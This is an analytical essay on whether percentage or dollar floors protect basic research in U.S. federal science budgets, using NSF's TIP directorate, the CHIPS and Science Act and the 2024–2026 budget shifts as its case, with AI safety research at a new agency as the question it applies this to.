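# Minimum Shares for Basic Research in Federal Science Budgets, and Whether a Floor Would Protect Safety Research at a New AI Agency

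## How federal research money is set, and what a minimum share does

A minimum share, or floor, is a rule that at least a stated percentage or amount of a budget goes to a named purpose. In American science policy, supporters of basic research tend to ask for one when Congress creates a research body with a technological mission. Such a body is funded to produce something usable, and researchers whose work has no product in view worry that the money will come out of their own funding. In 2022, Congress created a body of this kind, the Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP), within the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research outside medicine.

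Companies and regions that want a technology will lobby for the program that develops it, but basic research has no comparable constituency. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) said in the 2016 budget that private firms have too little incentive to pay for some research that society needs, especially curiosity-driven research. Safety research on artificial intelligence (AI), meaning work on preventing, detecting or measuring harmful behavior and misuse of AI systems, is in a partly similar position. AI companies have reasons to do this research and do some of it, but much of the benefit goes to people who buy nothing from them. A new AI agency with a mandate to help industry would also hear from industry first. Whether a guaranteed percentage would protect safety research there depends on how money moves from Congress to a laboratory, because a floor can fail at any step.

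### From authorization to award

The United States has no central research budget. Each agency draws up its own, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) explains, and analysts add them up afterwards. NSF accounted for only about 2 percent of the president's $181.4 billion request for research and development in fiscal year 2026. It is still the natural example here because its directorates divide the money largely by field of science, and TIP competes with them for it.

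An authorization is a law that creates a program and recommends how much to spend on it, without providing the money. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress authorized $17.8 billion for NSF in 2026, including $3.8 billion for TIP, but it then provided $8.75 billion for the whole agency. Appropriations also fell below the levels in the authorization laws of 2002, 2007 and 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). Authorizations can still bind the agency. Joel Widder, a longtime advocate for NSF, argues in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026) that every authorization since 2007 has given it new duties that it must carry out whether or not Congress funds them. If he is right, a new body with a legal charter has a claim on whatever money Congress does provide, and older programs without a charter are easier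 to cut.

The money comes from an appropriation, a law that Congress is supposed to pass every year before October. The president signed the 2026 act on January 23, 2026, almost four months late. The act funded NSF through six accounts: $7,176.5 million for research and related activities, $938.3 million for education in science and engineering, $251 million for large facilities, and a combined total of about $384 million for operations, the inspector general and the National Science Board, which governs the agency.

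NSF funds its six core directorates (biology, computing, engineering, geosciences, mathematics and physical sciences, and social sciences), TIP and several smaller offices from its research account. Congress normally sets this account as one sum. The Congressional Research Service notes that neither the House nor the Senate committee bill for 2026 gave a figure for any of these directorates, which left the split to NSF. NSF has wide discretion over that split. The account was exactly the same size in 2024 and 2026, yet according to Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, TIP's funding rose 46 percent while the core directorates' combined funding fell 16 percent.

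Congress can say more about the split in report language, the instructions that its committees publish alongside an appropriation. For 2026 the Senate committee set a floor for LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory, by asking for "not less than" $49 million to run its two sites. It set a ceiling for TIP's regional technology partnerships by asking for "up to" $200 million. The final agreement directed NSF to spread money equitably among the basic research directorates and TIP, and to cut no directorate by more than 5 percent from its 2024 level, according to COSSA's *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). The limit on cuts gives each directorate a floor, but it appears in instructions to the agency rather than in the act's list of accounts.

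NSF then has to turn one large sum into a spending plan. OMB controls the release of the money through apportionments, documents that state how much an agency may commit and on what conditions. OpenOMB's *Research and Related Activities* reproduces the conditions on the research account during fiscal 2026, which included a requirement that NSF submit a detailed plan within 15 calendar days. Without a plan, NSF could commit money only for salaries and legally required payments. NSF filed a plan on June 12, 2026, when less than four months of the fiscal year remained. A later apportionment covers an estimated $1.7 billion that NSF carried past October 1, 2026. OpenOMB also shows that NSF must send OMB a new plan before it departs from the June 12 one. This requirement keeps OMB informed but does not fix what any directorate receives.

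Congressional committees use such plans too. In its *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, which covers other agencies, the Senate Appropriations Committee asks for an operating plan within 45 days of enactment. The committees use the plan as a baseline for judging later shifts of money. If an agency files late, or files a plan that already includes the shift, they have little basis for comparison.

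In the last step, reviewers and program officers choose among proposals. The Senate Appropriations Committee expected the 2026 sum to support nearly 10,000 new competitive awards. A directorate can receive its full amount and still pick more applied proposals than it did the year before, so a floor for a directorate's budget does not guarantee a floor for a particular kind of research.

### What counts as basic research

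A floor for a kind of research needs a definition that an accountant can apply. Federal agencies use the definitions in Circular A-11, OMB's manual for preparing budgets, which the Congressional Research Service quotes. Basic research is "experimental or theoretical work undertaken primarily to acquire new knowledge" of the foundations of things. It may be done with broad applications in mind, but not a specific one. For example, studying how plant genomes change is basic research, but improving the genome of one crop species is not. Applied research is also done to acquire new knowledge, but is "directed primarily towards a specific practical aim or objective." Experimental development uses existing knowledge to create or improve products or processes.

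Whether research counts as basic or applied depends on its purpose, which is hard to observe from outside. Brigham Young University's *Activity Type Definitions* illustrates this with paired examples. A researcher who studies blood to learn what affects coagulation does basic research, while one who studies how a new chickenpox vaccine affects coagulation does applied research, though the two could share a laboratory and most of their methods. The guide's definition of basic research also differs slightly from OMB's. It counts research as basic only if no particular use is in mind, while OMB allows a general one.

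"Use-inspired" research, which seeks fundamental understanding because a practical problem calls for it, falls in this gap. It is not among the circular's categories, and NSF associates it with both curiosity-driven and translational research. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (2026), Brian Stone, who is performing the duties of NSF's director, groups it with curiosity-driven work as "foundational research" and separately lists translational efforts, which carry results toward application. In NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), it appears alongside translational research in TIP's planned technology accelerators, which are meant to bring products to market faster. A floor for "basic and use-inspired research" could therefore cover a good part of what a technology directorate does anyway.

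According to NSF, most research money has no label in the budget, and every agency that spends more than $10 million a year on research and development reports to OMB how much of that spending it classifies as basic research, applied research and development. NSF's actual totals are known only after it allocates its appropriation. Anyone checking a floor for basic research would be doing so late and relying on the agency's own classification.

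Definitions also vary by purpose and change over time. NCSES's *Definitions of Research and Development*, a compilation by the federal statistics center for science, has separate entries for budget, procurement, tax, accounting and survey purposes. The center's *Statistical Definition of Development Clarified* reports that in July 2016 OMB told agencies to leave certain late-stage military work out of "development," which affected the reported federal total. If a law had guaranteed basic research a percentage of that total, removing this work would have raised the percentage without any new grants. The circular has no category for safety research, so a floor for it would need a new definition.

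### Drift and displacement

People who ask for a floor may want to prevent mission drift or displacement. Mission drift is a gradual shift of a body's work away from the purpose it was given, as when a technology directorate starts with a mix of basic and applied projects and ends up with almost none of the basic ones. Displacement occurs when money for a new purpose is taken from an old one instead of added to it, and it hurts programs outside the new body. A new directorate can keep its promised mix of projects and still grow by taking money from other programs.

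A hypothetical agency with a budget of $1 billion a year illustrates the difference. It spends $800 million on older programs, all of them basic research, and gives $200 million to a new technology body, which spends 40 percent of its money on basic research. The next year, Congress provides the same total, and the agency moves $100 million from the older programs to the new body.

| Millions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2, no floor | Year 2, 40 percent floor inside the new body |
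|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole agency | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Older programs | 800 | 700 | 700 |
| New body | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| Basic research inside the new body | 80 | 30 | 120 |
| Basic research in the whole agency | 880 | 730 | 820 |

Without a floor, the share of the new body's money that goes to basic research gradually falls to 10 percent. With the floor, the body's basic research grows by half, and an auditor would find full compliance. The floor adds $90 million to basic research that year. But the older programs lose $100 million with or without the floor, and even with it, basic research across the agency falls by $60 million.

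If *T* is the agency's total budget, *N* is the new body's budget and *f* is the share of *N* reserved for basic research, then basic research gets *T* − (1 − *f*)*N*. This assumes that the older programs fund only basic research and that the new body spends no more on it than the floor requires. Each dollar moved from the older programs to the new body reduces basic research funding by 1 − *f* dollars, or 60 cents with a 40 percent floor. Raising the floor reduces the loss, but only a 100 percent floor eliminates it, and the new body would then no longer be a technology program.

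### Kinds of protection

A *share floor* guarantees a percentage of some base amount, and its effect depends on which base is used. In the example, the base was the new body's budget. If Congress had instead required 85 percent of the whole agency's money to go to basic research, the second year's $820 million would have fallen short, at only 82 percent. To comply, the agency would have had to hold the new body to $250 million or raise the new body's basic share to half. A floor on the whole agency's budget can therefore limit displacement, but it doesn't protect basic research when the total falls. NSF's 2027 budget was still undecided in early December 2026. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reported a modest increase in the Senate draft and a 20 percent cut in the House draft. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27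 Appropriations Bills* puts the totals at $8.83 billion in the Senate bill and $7 billion in the House bill, so a floor of 10 percent of the agency's budget would guarantee $883 million or $700 million. Drafters also soften percentages with qualifying language. The Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025) includes a target of 17 percent of NSF research funding for states that have historically won little of it, but only "to the maximum extent practicable."

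A *dollar floor* sets a minimum amount in dollars. For example, OMB's proposed wording for NSF's 2026 research account reserved at least $109,310,000 for logistics in Antarctica. Unlike a percentage floor, a dollar floor protects the same amount when the total budget shrinks. But inflation erodes its value, and it does little to stop the protected share from falling as a body grows. The invented agency could keep $80 million of basic research in its new body while the share fell from 40 percent to 27 percent. An $800 million floor for the older programs would have prevented the displacement entirely.

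Some protections restrict the new body instead of setting an amount for the older programs. Under a *hold-harmless clause*, the new body gets no money, or makes no new awards, in any year when the older programs' funding falls. The agency then has no reason to move money from those programs to the new body, because doing so would shut the new body down. But the clause would also take effect when the older programs lost money for other reasons. If Congress cut the invented agency's budget by a tenth and the agency spread the cut evenly, the new body would lose its remaining $180 million as well. Legislators who like the new body will want exceptions to the clause, and any exception would make it less effective at deterring the agency from taking the older programs' money.

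A *no-transfer clause* forbids moving money from existing programs into the new body. It works best at the start, when an agency might be tempted to fill a new directorate with old programs. It is weaker in later years because each appropriation is fresh money. An agency that cuts older programs by $100 million, to $700 million, and plans $300 million for the new body can argue that it has moved nothing, since the older programs never held that $100 million in the new budget. To prevent this, a drafter has to name an earlier year as the baseline, which makes the clause close to a dollar floor.

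Finally, Congress can put the new body or the older programs in a *separate account* with its own appropriation. NSF's education programs have one. The president's 2026 request would have merged it into the research account, where NSF could have set the amount for education each year. Congress refused and appropriated $938.3 million specifically for education. That was still 20 percent less than the year before, while the same act held the research account level. With a separate account, appropriators decide how to divide the money instead of the agency, but they too may favor some programs over others.

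## What the bills for NSF's technology directorate promised to protect

The first bill for a technology directorate at NSF combined several percentage floors with a hold-harmless clause and a no-transfer clause. Congress had dropped all of them by the time it passed the CHIPS and Science Act in the summer of 2022, so the law does not guarantee basic research a minimum share of the directorate's money.

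### The 2020 bill

Senators Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Endless Frontier Act on May 21, 2020. They proposed $100 billion over five years for a new Directorate for Technology at NSF, whose entire budget was about $8.5 billion in 2021. The bill would have renamed NSF the National Science and Technology Foundation and given it one deputy director for science and another for technology. The new directorate could have hired program managers like those at DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, and chosen projects without peer review.

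The bill set five minimums for the directorate's spending in each of ten key technology areas, such as AI, quantum computing and biotechnology, according to the *Summary* (2020) that the Association of American Universities (AAU) wrote for its members, which are large research universities. At least 35 percent of the money had to go to university technology centers, 15 percent to scholarships and other student support, 5 percent to moving technology from laboratory to market, 10 percent to test beds, and 15 percent to NSF's other directorates. These minimums add up to 80 percent, so the directorate could choose how to spend the remaining fifth of its budget.

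None of these was a floor for basic research specifically. The university centers would have both done fundamental research and developed innovations, and the bill did not divide their 35 percent between the two. The 15 percent for other directorates came closest. Out of $100 billion, it guaranteed them at least $15 billion over five years, an average of $3 billion a year, or more than a third of NSF's budget at the time. But the money had to advance one of the ten technology areas, so a materials physicist stood to gain more from it than an astronomer.

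The two other clauses were meant to keep the directorate from taking money from NSF's older programs. Under the hold-harmless clause, the directorate would get no appropriation in any year when NSF's funding, adjusted for inflation, was lower than the year before. The no-transfer clause barred NSF from moving money from its other parts into the directorate, but the directorate could still send money to them. These clauses protected the older programs more than the 15 percent floor did, because with a floor that low, each dollar NSF moved into the directorate could still have cost basic research 85 cents.

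The bill also required NSF to send Congress a yearly report on its unfunded priorities and the award rate in each directorate. Congress could then have seen whether, for example, biologists' chances of winning a grant were falling while the technology directorate grew.

University groups welcomed the proposal. The Science Coalition, a group of research universities, applauded the sponsors within a week in *Lawmakers Call for $100 Billion Investment in Technology Directorate* (2020). The Association of Public and Land-grant Universities (APLU) thanked them for letting it provide input.

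### The Senate's rewrite

The sponsors reintroduced the bill in April 2021, and the Senate Commerce Committee took it up on May 12. Ambrose (2021), in *Senate Taking Endless Frontier Act Dispute Into Floor Debate*, reports that the directorate's proposed funding fell from $100 billion to about $45 billion at that meeting. The cut came in a substitute, a complete replacement text, from the committee's leaders, Maria Cantwell and Roger Wicker. The substitute also set funding targets for the rest of NSF, which the original bill had not done. Wicker said it "preserves the core basic research mission" of the agency.

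Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico then proposed to take a further $16 billion from the directorate and to recommend $17 billion for the Department of Energy, which would work on the same technologies. The day before, Luján and 19 other senators had complained to Schumer that the bill could undermine the department's national laboratories. Fifteen of the senators came from states with such a laboratory. Young called the amendment a "poison pill" and said it would "gut" the directorate, but the committee adopted it 23 to 5.

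A U.S. Senate text from that month, with totals that match the amended bill, gives the directorate $29 billion over fiscal years 2022 to 2026 and the rest of NSF $52 billion. It replaces most of the minimum percentages with dollar amounts that add up to the directorate's entire budget. Each year 33 percent would go to innovation centers, 18 percent to students, 15 percent to research and development awards, 14 percent to technology transfer, 10 percent to test beds, and 10 percent to collaboration with NSF's other directorates. Technology transfer's share had almost tripled since 2020, while the other directorates' share had fallen by a third. The amount for the other directorates fell from at least $15 billion to $2.9 billion.

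The Senate Commerce Committee's summary, *The Endless Frontier Act* (2021), describes the $2.9 billion as support for "basic research collaboration." But the bill allowed the money to pay for three kinds of joint work: research on basic questions relevant to the key technologies, studies of how people design and use those technologies and what social effects follow, and workforce training. It set no minimum for the first kind, so NSF could have complied while spending the full 10 percent on training.

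The hold-harmless clause survived in a milder form. It barred NSF's director from making new awards through the directorate in any year when the appropriation for the rest of NSF fell below the previous year's figure, adjusted for inflation. Existing grants could continue, whereas the earlier version would have denied the directorate an appropriation. If the rest of NSF received $9 billion in one year and prices rose by 3 percent, it would need $9.27 billion the next year. An appropriation of $9.2 billion would stop new awards, even though it was a $200 million increase.

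The clause was strict in such a year, but its protection was brief because it compared funding only with the previous year's level. If Congress cut the rest of NSF from $9 billion to $8.1 billion, new awards would stop. With 3 percent inflation, the next year's threshold would be only $8.34 billion, so an appropriation of $8.4 billion would let the awards resume while the older programs were still $600 million below their level before the cut.

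The test also relied on the amount "appropriated for the Directorate", which often does not exist because Congress normally leaves the split among directorates to NSF. If NSF had treated that amount as zero, the test would have compared the agency's whole budget from year to year and missed any money that NSF moved between directorates. Cuts by Congress, such as the one to education in fiscal 2026, would still have blocked new awards.

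The Senate text replaced the no-transfer clause with a section that let NSF's director move existing programs into the directorate if they "conduct activities in addition to basic research." The section named four programs, including the National AI Research Institutes and the Innovation Corps, which trains scientists to start companies, plus any others the director considered appropriate. A program that did only basic research would not have qualified, but one that also worked with companies could have.

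The drafters protected some existing money elsewhere in the same text. The Department of Energy's new funds had to supplement its earlier authorizations rather than replace them. NSF's inspector general got a floor of $33 million a year. Universities that won technology-transfer awards had to keep their own spending on technology transfer at about the level of the two previous years. The only protection for the older research directorates was the bar on new awards.

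### The House alternative

House members preferred a smaller directorate. In March 2021, Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House science committee, introduced the *National Science Foundation for the Future Act* (2021) with two Republicans and another Democrat. The bill proposed a Directorate for Science and Engineering Solutions. *CHIPS and Science Act Enshrines Policy for New NSF Technology Directorate* (2022), from FYI, the American Institute of Physics' policy news service, reports that senators were mainly concerned with competition with China, while the House wanted to protect NSF's traditional focus on fundamental research and also direct the new body toward broad social and economic needs.

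The amounts in the House bill reflect that aim. For fiscal 2022, the House-passed bill authorized $12.5 billion for NSF, including $1.4 billion for the new directorate. That left $11.1 billion for everything else, compared with $9 billion in the Senate bill. The directorate's share was 11 percent in the House bill and 17 percent in the Senate's. Over five years, the House proposed about $13 billion for the directorate, less than half of the Senate's $29 billion.

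This approach offers generous protection only if Congress appropriates what it authorizes. Senator Jerry Moran, the senior Republican responsible for NSF's appropriation, had already warned the Commerce Committee that it would be hard to get "anyplace close to the authorized levels."

### What Congress enacted

NSF created TIP in March 2022, before the two chambers had agreed but after appropriators had approved the idea. FYI reports that NSF gave the directorate $450 million for that year, mainly for programs transferred from other parts of the agency, including the Innovation Corps and small-business research grants. The 2020 bill's no-transfer clause would have prohibited these transfers.

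Negotiators from both chambers worked on a joint text from May 2022, but the talks stalled in early July. The Senate then considered passing only the subsidies for semiconductor factories, but a group of senators persuaded colleagues to attach the science provisions that negotiators had already settled (Ambrose and Thomas, 2022, *CHIPS and Science Act heads to Biden's desk*). The Senate passed the result by 64 votes to 33 on July 27, and the House by 243 to 187 the next day.

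U.S. Congress' *Research and Development, Competition, and Innovation Act, Title III* (2022), in Division B of Public Law 117-167, authorizes $81 billion for NSF over fiscal years 2023 to 2027, including $16.3 billion for TIP. The figure often given for TIP, about $20 billion, includes another $4 billion for scholarships and fellowships in the key technology areas. The law authorizes that money under NSF's education budget but requires NSF to fund the awards through TIP.

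| | 2020 bill | 2021 Senate text | 2022 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| New directorate, five years | $100 billion | $29.0 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Rest of NSF, five years | No target | $52.0 billion | $64.7 billion |
| Share for NSF's other directorates | At least 15 percent | 10 percent | None |
| Hold-harmless clause | No money for the directorate | No new awards | None |
| No-transfer clause | Yes | None; NSF may move programs in | None |

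Neither the section that authorizes NSF's funding nor the subtitle that establishes TIP contains a minimum share for basic research, a hold-harmless clause or a no-transfer clause. TIP's charter begins at section 19101 of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, and the 2026 printing contains no funding minimum in TIP's purposes, activities or requirements.

Congress kept the Senate's description of the work that the 10 percent transfer would have funded, but dropped the percentage. Section 19103 directs NSF to have TIP work with other directorates, including "to pursue basic questions about natural, human, and physical phenomena," which is almost unchanged from the Senate text. Congress also added safety and security to the questions about technology that TIP and the other directorates may study together. AI is first on the law's list of key technologies, so research on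 AI safety fits the charter, but TIP does not have to spend any set amount on it.

The directorate's stated mission also moved away from basic research. The 2020 bill aimed to strengthen American leadership in the key technologies "through fundamental research," and under the 2021 text the directorate was to support "basic and applied research." The enacted purposes instead mention "use-inspired and translational research." Even a 50 percent floor for research within TIP's stated mission would therefore have done little to protect research with no practical use in mind.

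Congress set percentages for other purposes in the same subtitle. At least 10 percent of the scholarship money must go to community-college programs, and outside partners must pay at least 25 percent of the cost of the new Translation Accelerators, partnerships that bring research to market. Elsewhere, Congress set a rising share of NSF funding for states that win few grants. It recommended that $6.5 billion of TIP's $16.3 billion go to those accelerators and regional technology partnerships, $3.1 billion to helping universities commercialize research, and $1 billion to research and development awards.

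The law does require NSF to hire the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to evaluate TIP once it has operated for six years. The Academies must assess TIP's effect on NSF's "primary science mission" and recommend how much money TIP should get. TIP reaches six years in March 2028, about half a year after the end of the last fiscal year for which the law authorizes funds, so any displacement would already have happened by then.

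### What the two sides gained and lost

The final law has almost exactly the same five-year total for NSF as the Senate text, $81 billion, though its five years begin a year later. The bargain changed how the money was split. If TIP's scholarships count as TIP money, and the Senate's 10 percent transfer counts as money for the rest of NSF, then the amount for the rest of NSF rose from $54.9 billion to $60.7 billion. In effect, the defenders of basic research got larger recommended amounts but not the rules.

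That was a poor exchange unless Congress followed the recommendations. A percentage floor applies to whatever sum Congress provides, and a hold-harmless clause matters most when that sum is smaller than hoped. Some scientific organizations saw the risk and asked that the bill include a mandatory "down payment" of $10 billion for NSF and two other science agencies. Ambrose and Thomas report that Congress did not include it.

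Supporters of a large technology directorate believed they had lost. Young had argued that even $100 billion over five years was modest, because a national commission on AI had recommended raising federal spending on non-defense AI research to $32 billion a year. In *Congress Should Fully Fund NSF's TIP Directorate*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors an active technology policy, argues that the earlier bill gave the directorate about two-thirds of the new funding and the final law only a quarter. ITIF blames "intense university lobbying for no-strings-attached funding."

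ITIF's figures make the fall in TIP's share look much larger than it was because they use two different bases. Two-thirds is a share of the new money, while a quarter is a share of NSF's whole authorization. If NSF had stayed at $8.5 billion a year, it would have received $42.5 billion over five years, so both the Senate text and the law added about $38.5 billion. TIP's share of that added money, counting transfers and scholarships as before, fell from 68 percent to 53 percent.

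On the available evidence, university lobbying also cannot explain most of the reduction. The directorate's proposed budget fell by $83.7 billion between the first bill and the law. The Commerce Committee cut about $71 billion of that at its May 2021 meeting, and the last $16 billion of the committee's cuts went to help the Energy Department's laboratories. University associations had publicly welcomed the $100 billion version. ITIF's explanation fits the final $12.7 billion better, because House negotiators wanted to protect fundamental research. However, FYI attributes that position to the House and does not mention lobbying by universities.

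ITIF has a stronger case when it complains that Congress never funded the directorate at the level it had authorized. Its headline figure of $410 million counts only supplemental appropriations. Including the money NSF assigned to TIP from its regular budget, ITIF puts the total at $2.1 billion. It compares this with the full $20 billion authorized over five years, although two of those years remained. But even the $8.4 billion authorized for the first three years was four times what TIP got. ITIF wants $1 billion for TIP in fiscal 2026, rising by $1 billion a year to $4 billion.

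Some of ITIF's other proposals are what the House had feared. ITIF wants TIP to help along "the shift of NSF from basic, curiosity-driven research to competitiveness-driven innovations." It worries about mission drift in the opposite direction, and would have government auditors check every two years that TIP still gives priority to translational work with industry. It also recommends that NSF move its Engineering Research Centers and Industry-University Cooperative Research Centers into TIP. The Senate's 2021 text listed the Cooperative Research Centers among the programs NSF could transfer. The 2020 bill would have barred NSF from moving the centers' money, but TIP's charter has no such bar.

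## What happened to NSF's core research budgets from 2021 to 2026

The core directorates' combined budget stayed roughly level in dollars from 2021 through 2025, then dropped sharply in 2026, when TIP's budget jumped. TIP's gain equals only a third of what the core directorates lost, so its growth cannot explain most of the drop. The percentage floors in the early bills would have replaced very little of that loss.

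### How TIP grew

Besides the small-business research grants and the Innovation Corps, TIP inherited Partnerships for Innovation, which helps researchers turn NSF-funded discoveries into products, and the Convergence Accelerator, which pays teams from several fields to work on a practical problem on a tight schedule. NSF spent $369 million on these programs in 2021, according to Widder, who uses figures that NSF adjusted to make the years comparable. Since this spending on practical work predates TIP, only growth beyond $369 million can count as displacement.

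| Fiscal year | TIP, millions of dollars | NSF research account, millions of dollars | TIP's amount as a percentage of the account |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2021 | 369 | 7,347 | 5.0 |
| 2022 | about 450 | 7,000 | 6.4 |
| 2023 | about 880 | 7,827 | 11.2 |
| 2024 | 618 | 7,177 | 8.6 |
| 2025 | 618 | 7,177 | 8.6 |
| 2026 (plan) | 901 | 7,177 | 12.6 |

The account totals come from NSF's 2027 budget request, and the 2021 and 2023 totals include one-time supplements. The 2022 figure for TIP is its initial allocation, which may not be fully comparable with the others.

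TIP's first big increase came in 2023, when Congress gave NSF about $1 billion more than the year before and NSF put roughly half of it into TIP. The core directorates got increases of 3 to 5 percent over two years, or 10 percent for the smallest of them, and Widder notes that inflation more than cancelled these out. All of the new money was temporary. NSF's tables show that it came from a $1,038 million supplement, while the regular appropriation fell slightly below the 2022 total.

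Congress did not repeat the supplement in 2024, and NSF's total fell by 8 percent. TIP, the technology directorate, fell by about 30 percent. It had received 9 percent of NSF's money in 2023 but accounted for almost a third of the cut, which left a smaller cut for the older directorates. Widder's percentages imply that the core directorates' combined budget in 2024 was only about 1 percent below its 2021 level, before adjusting for inflation, and that nearly all of their loss in dollars came after 2024.

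### The same account in 2024 and 2026

Congress put the same $7,176.5 million into the research account in 2024 and 2026, so comparing the two years comes close to isolating changes in how NSF divided the money. For 2026, NSF planned to give TIP $283 million more than in 2024 and the six core directorates $860 million less. By Widder's figures, the social sciences lost 40 percent, biology 27 percent, geosciences 22 percent and engineering 17 percent.

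Widder is an advocate for NSF and argues that TIP has come at the expense of its older research, so his totals are worth checking against NSF's own tables. The core directorates total $5,382 million in the 2024 plan in NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* (2025), if geosciences excludes the separate polar program and the social sciences include the federal statistics center. A loss of $860 million is 16 percent of that total, which matches Widder's figure. His percentages for the four directorates above account for about $680 million of the loss. The remaining loss of around $180 million would be 7 percent of the combined budgets for computing and for mathematics and physical sciences, which is consistent with his statement that all six directorates lost more than 5 percent.

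The 2026 column is harder to confirm because NSF's request for 2027 lists the 2026 split as "TBD," but the White House (2026) published estimates by directorate in its April budget. The table compares these estimates with NSF's plans for 2024 and 2025, its request for 2027, and the minimum each directorate should have kept under Congress's instruction to cut none by more than 5 percent.

| Millions of dollars | 2024 plan | 2025 plan | 2026 minimum | 2026 April estimate | 2027 request |
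|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology | 790 | 795 | 750 | 598 | 225 |
| Computing | 989 | 933 | 940 | 1,004 | 346 |
| Engineering | 741 | 738 | 704 | 615 | 185 |
| Geosciences | 1,017 | 1,021 | 966 | 765 | 426 |
| Mathematics and physical sciences | 1,554 | 1,548 | 1,476 | 1,324 | 515 |
| Social sciences, with statistics center | 290 | 224 | 276 | 154 | 44 |
| Six core directorates | 5,382 | 5,258 | 5,112 | 4,460 | 1,742 |
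| TIP | 618 | 618 | 587 | 898 | 350 |

Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding. The April estimates include a little money left over from 2025. In those estimates, the core directorates have lost $922 million since 2024, somewhat more than in Widder's figures, and TIP has gained $280 million, almost the same as in Widder's.

The only major conflict is over computing, whose budget the White House put slightly above its 2024 level and Widder puts down by more than 5 percent. He used a later plan, so NSF may have cut computing after April and restored some money to other fields. By either account, the core directorates' planned budgets fell by at least $860 million in total.

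The account was the same size in both years, but NSF itself had changed, so a comparison of the two years reflects both TIP's growth and a new administration's choices. Widder, who calls this comparison "the cleanest experiment we will ever get," himself reports that NSF had lost about a third of its staff since January 2025 and had no permanent director. In April 2026 the White House dismissed the entire National Science Board.

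### The 5 percent instruction

NSF's biology directorate ended up between $150 million and $175 million below the minimum set by the instruction. Its 2024 budget was $789.6 million, so a 5 percent cut would have left it with $750 million. The April estimate was $598 million, and Widder's 27 percent cut works out to about $576 million. Van Deelen (2026), in the earth science magazine *Eos*, also reported that biology had lost $200 million.

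NSF might have disputed the baseline. The instruction refers to the "fiscal year 2024 enacted level," but Congress had not enacted a separate 2024 amount for biology. NSF's plan for that year is the nearest equivalent. Another possible baseline is the amount NSF committed to biology in 2024, $820 million according to OMB, which would have raised the minimum to $779 million and made the breach larger.

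The instruction allowed the six core directorates to lose a combined $269 million, but they lost more than three times that amount. The permitted cuts would have covered nearly all of TIP's $283 million increase, so TIP's growth alone does not explain the larger loss. The limit appeared in report language rather than in the act, which affects whether NSF had to obey it.

### The June cuts and X-Labs

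Program managers learned of the cuts late. Mervis reported in *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say* (*Science*, June 2026) that NSF was cutting hundreds of basic research programs by 20 to 30 percent or more, although its overall budget was down just 3 percent. He had obtained a June 18 memo from the head of a unit in mathematics and physical sciences that had lost 30 percent of its budget of about $260 million. The unit learned of the loss five months after Congress passed the appropriation, with a little over three months left in the fiscal year. The memo told staff to withdraw recommendations for awards already in the queue and, van Deelen adds, to say nothing to the researchers concerned.

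Some programs lost a far larger share of their budgets than their directorates did. The geosciences directorate's total fell by 22 percent, but sources told *Science* that its three core research programs were each cut by 60 percent. Fixed costs probably explain much of the gap. NSF classified $474 million of the 2024 geosciences budget as research infrastructure, such as ships and observatories, which left $544 million for everything else. If NSF had spared the infrastructure, a 22 percent cut to the whole directorate would have taken 41 percent of the rest. A floor on a directorate's total would therefore protect its research grants much less than the percentage suggests.

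Mervis's sources suspected that NSF wanted the money for X-Labs, a TIP initiative it had announced in May. NSF planned to spend $1.5 billion on perhaps half a dozen independent research teams, giving each up to $300 million over six years. It would pay them through flexible contracts outside the normal grant rules. The 2026 appropriation contained no money for X-Labs, and NSF declined to say where the money would come from.

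X-Labs could account for the core directorates' whole loss only if NSF had set aside several years of payments at once. Each team was to receive $10 million to $50 million a year, so six teams would cost at most $300 million a year. That is close to TIP's gain but far below the core directorates' loss. The suspicion was still reasonable, because the initiative was large, new and unfunded, and it belonged to the only directorate that was growing.

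Nature's *NSF set to issue lowest number of new grants in four decades* (2026) reported in August that NSF was withholding $1 billion for a special White House project. AIP's *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026) identifies the project as Grand Research Challenges, an initiative of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. NSF ended the fiscal year on September 30 with more than $1 billion uncommitted, which a spokesperson said it had carried over for "agency priorities that are aligned with broader administration initiatives."

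Such a large carryover was unusual. The research account had brought only $48 million into fiscal 2026, and the White House had estimated in April that nothing would be left over at the end of the year. Quinn (2026) points out in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* that the money does not lapse, because NSF has two years to spend it. Researchers still went without it that year. NSF's research commitments fell from $8.3 billion in 2025 to $6.4 billion in 2026, according to figures AIP cites from Grant Witness, a group that tracks federal grants. The number of awards fell from 10,937 in 2024 to 8,647 in 2025 and 6,218 in 2026.

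Widder's figures cover NSF's planned spending, so they may understate the core directorates' actual losses. They may also overstate what TIP received, because the published totals do not show which directorates' money NSF held back. Some of the lost funding may only be delayed. In August, NSF invited proposals for more than $1.5 billion in foundational research, a term it uses for both basic and use-inspired work. That money is for future awards, and the invitation does not show that NSF has restored the core directorates' budgets.

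### How much of the loss TIP caused

Most of the money that left the core directorates went to parts of NSF other than TIP. In the White House estimates, the largest increase was in Integrative Activities, a budget line for research across fields, shared infrastructure and "emerging national research priorities." It rose by $371 million, from $430 million in 2024 to $801 million in 2026. Polar programs gained $227 million, and mission support, which includes information technology, gained $97 million. Widder is right that TIP is the only directorate that grew, but that is partly because the other budget lines that grew are not directorates.

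The social sciences budget began to shrink before TIP's budget rose again. Excluding the statistics center, it fell 31 percent, from $216 million in NSF's 2024 plan to $150 million in its 2025 plan. TIP's planned budget was the same in both years, so the money cannot have gone there. Soon afterwards, the administration proposed closing the social sciences directorate.

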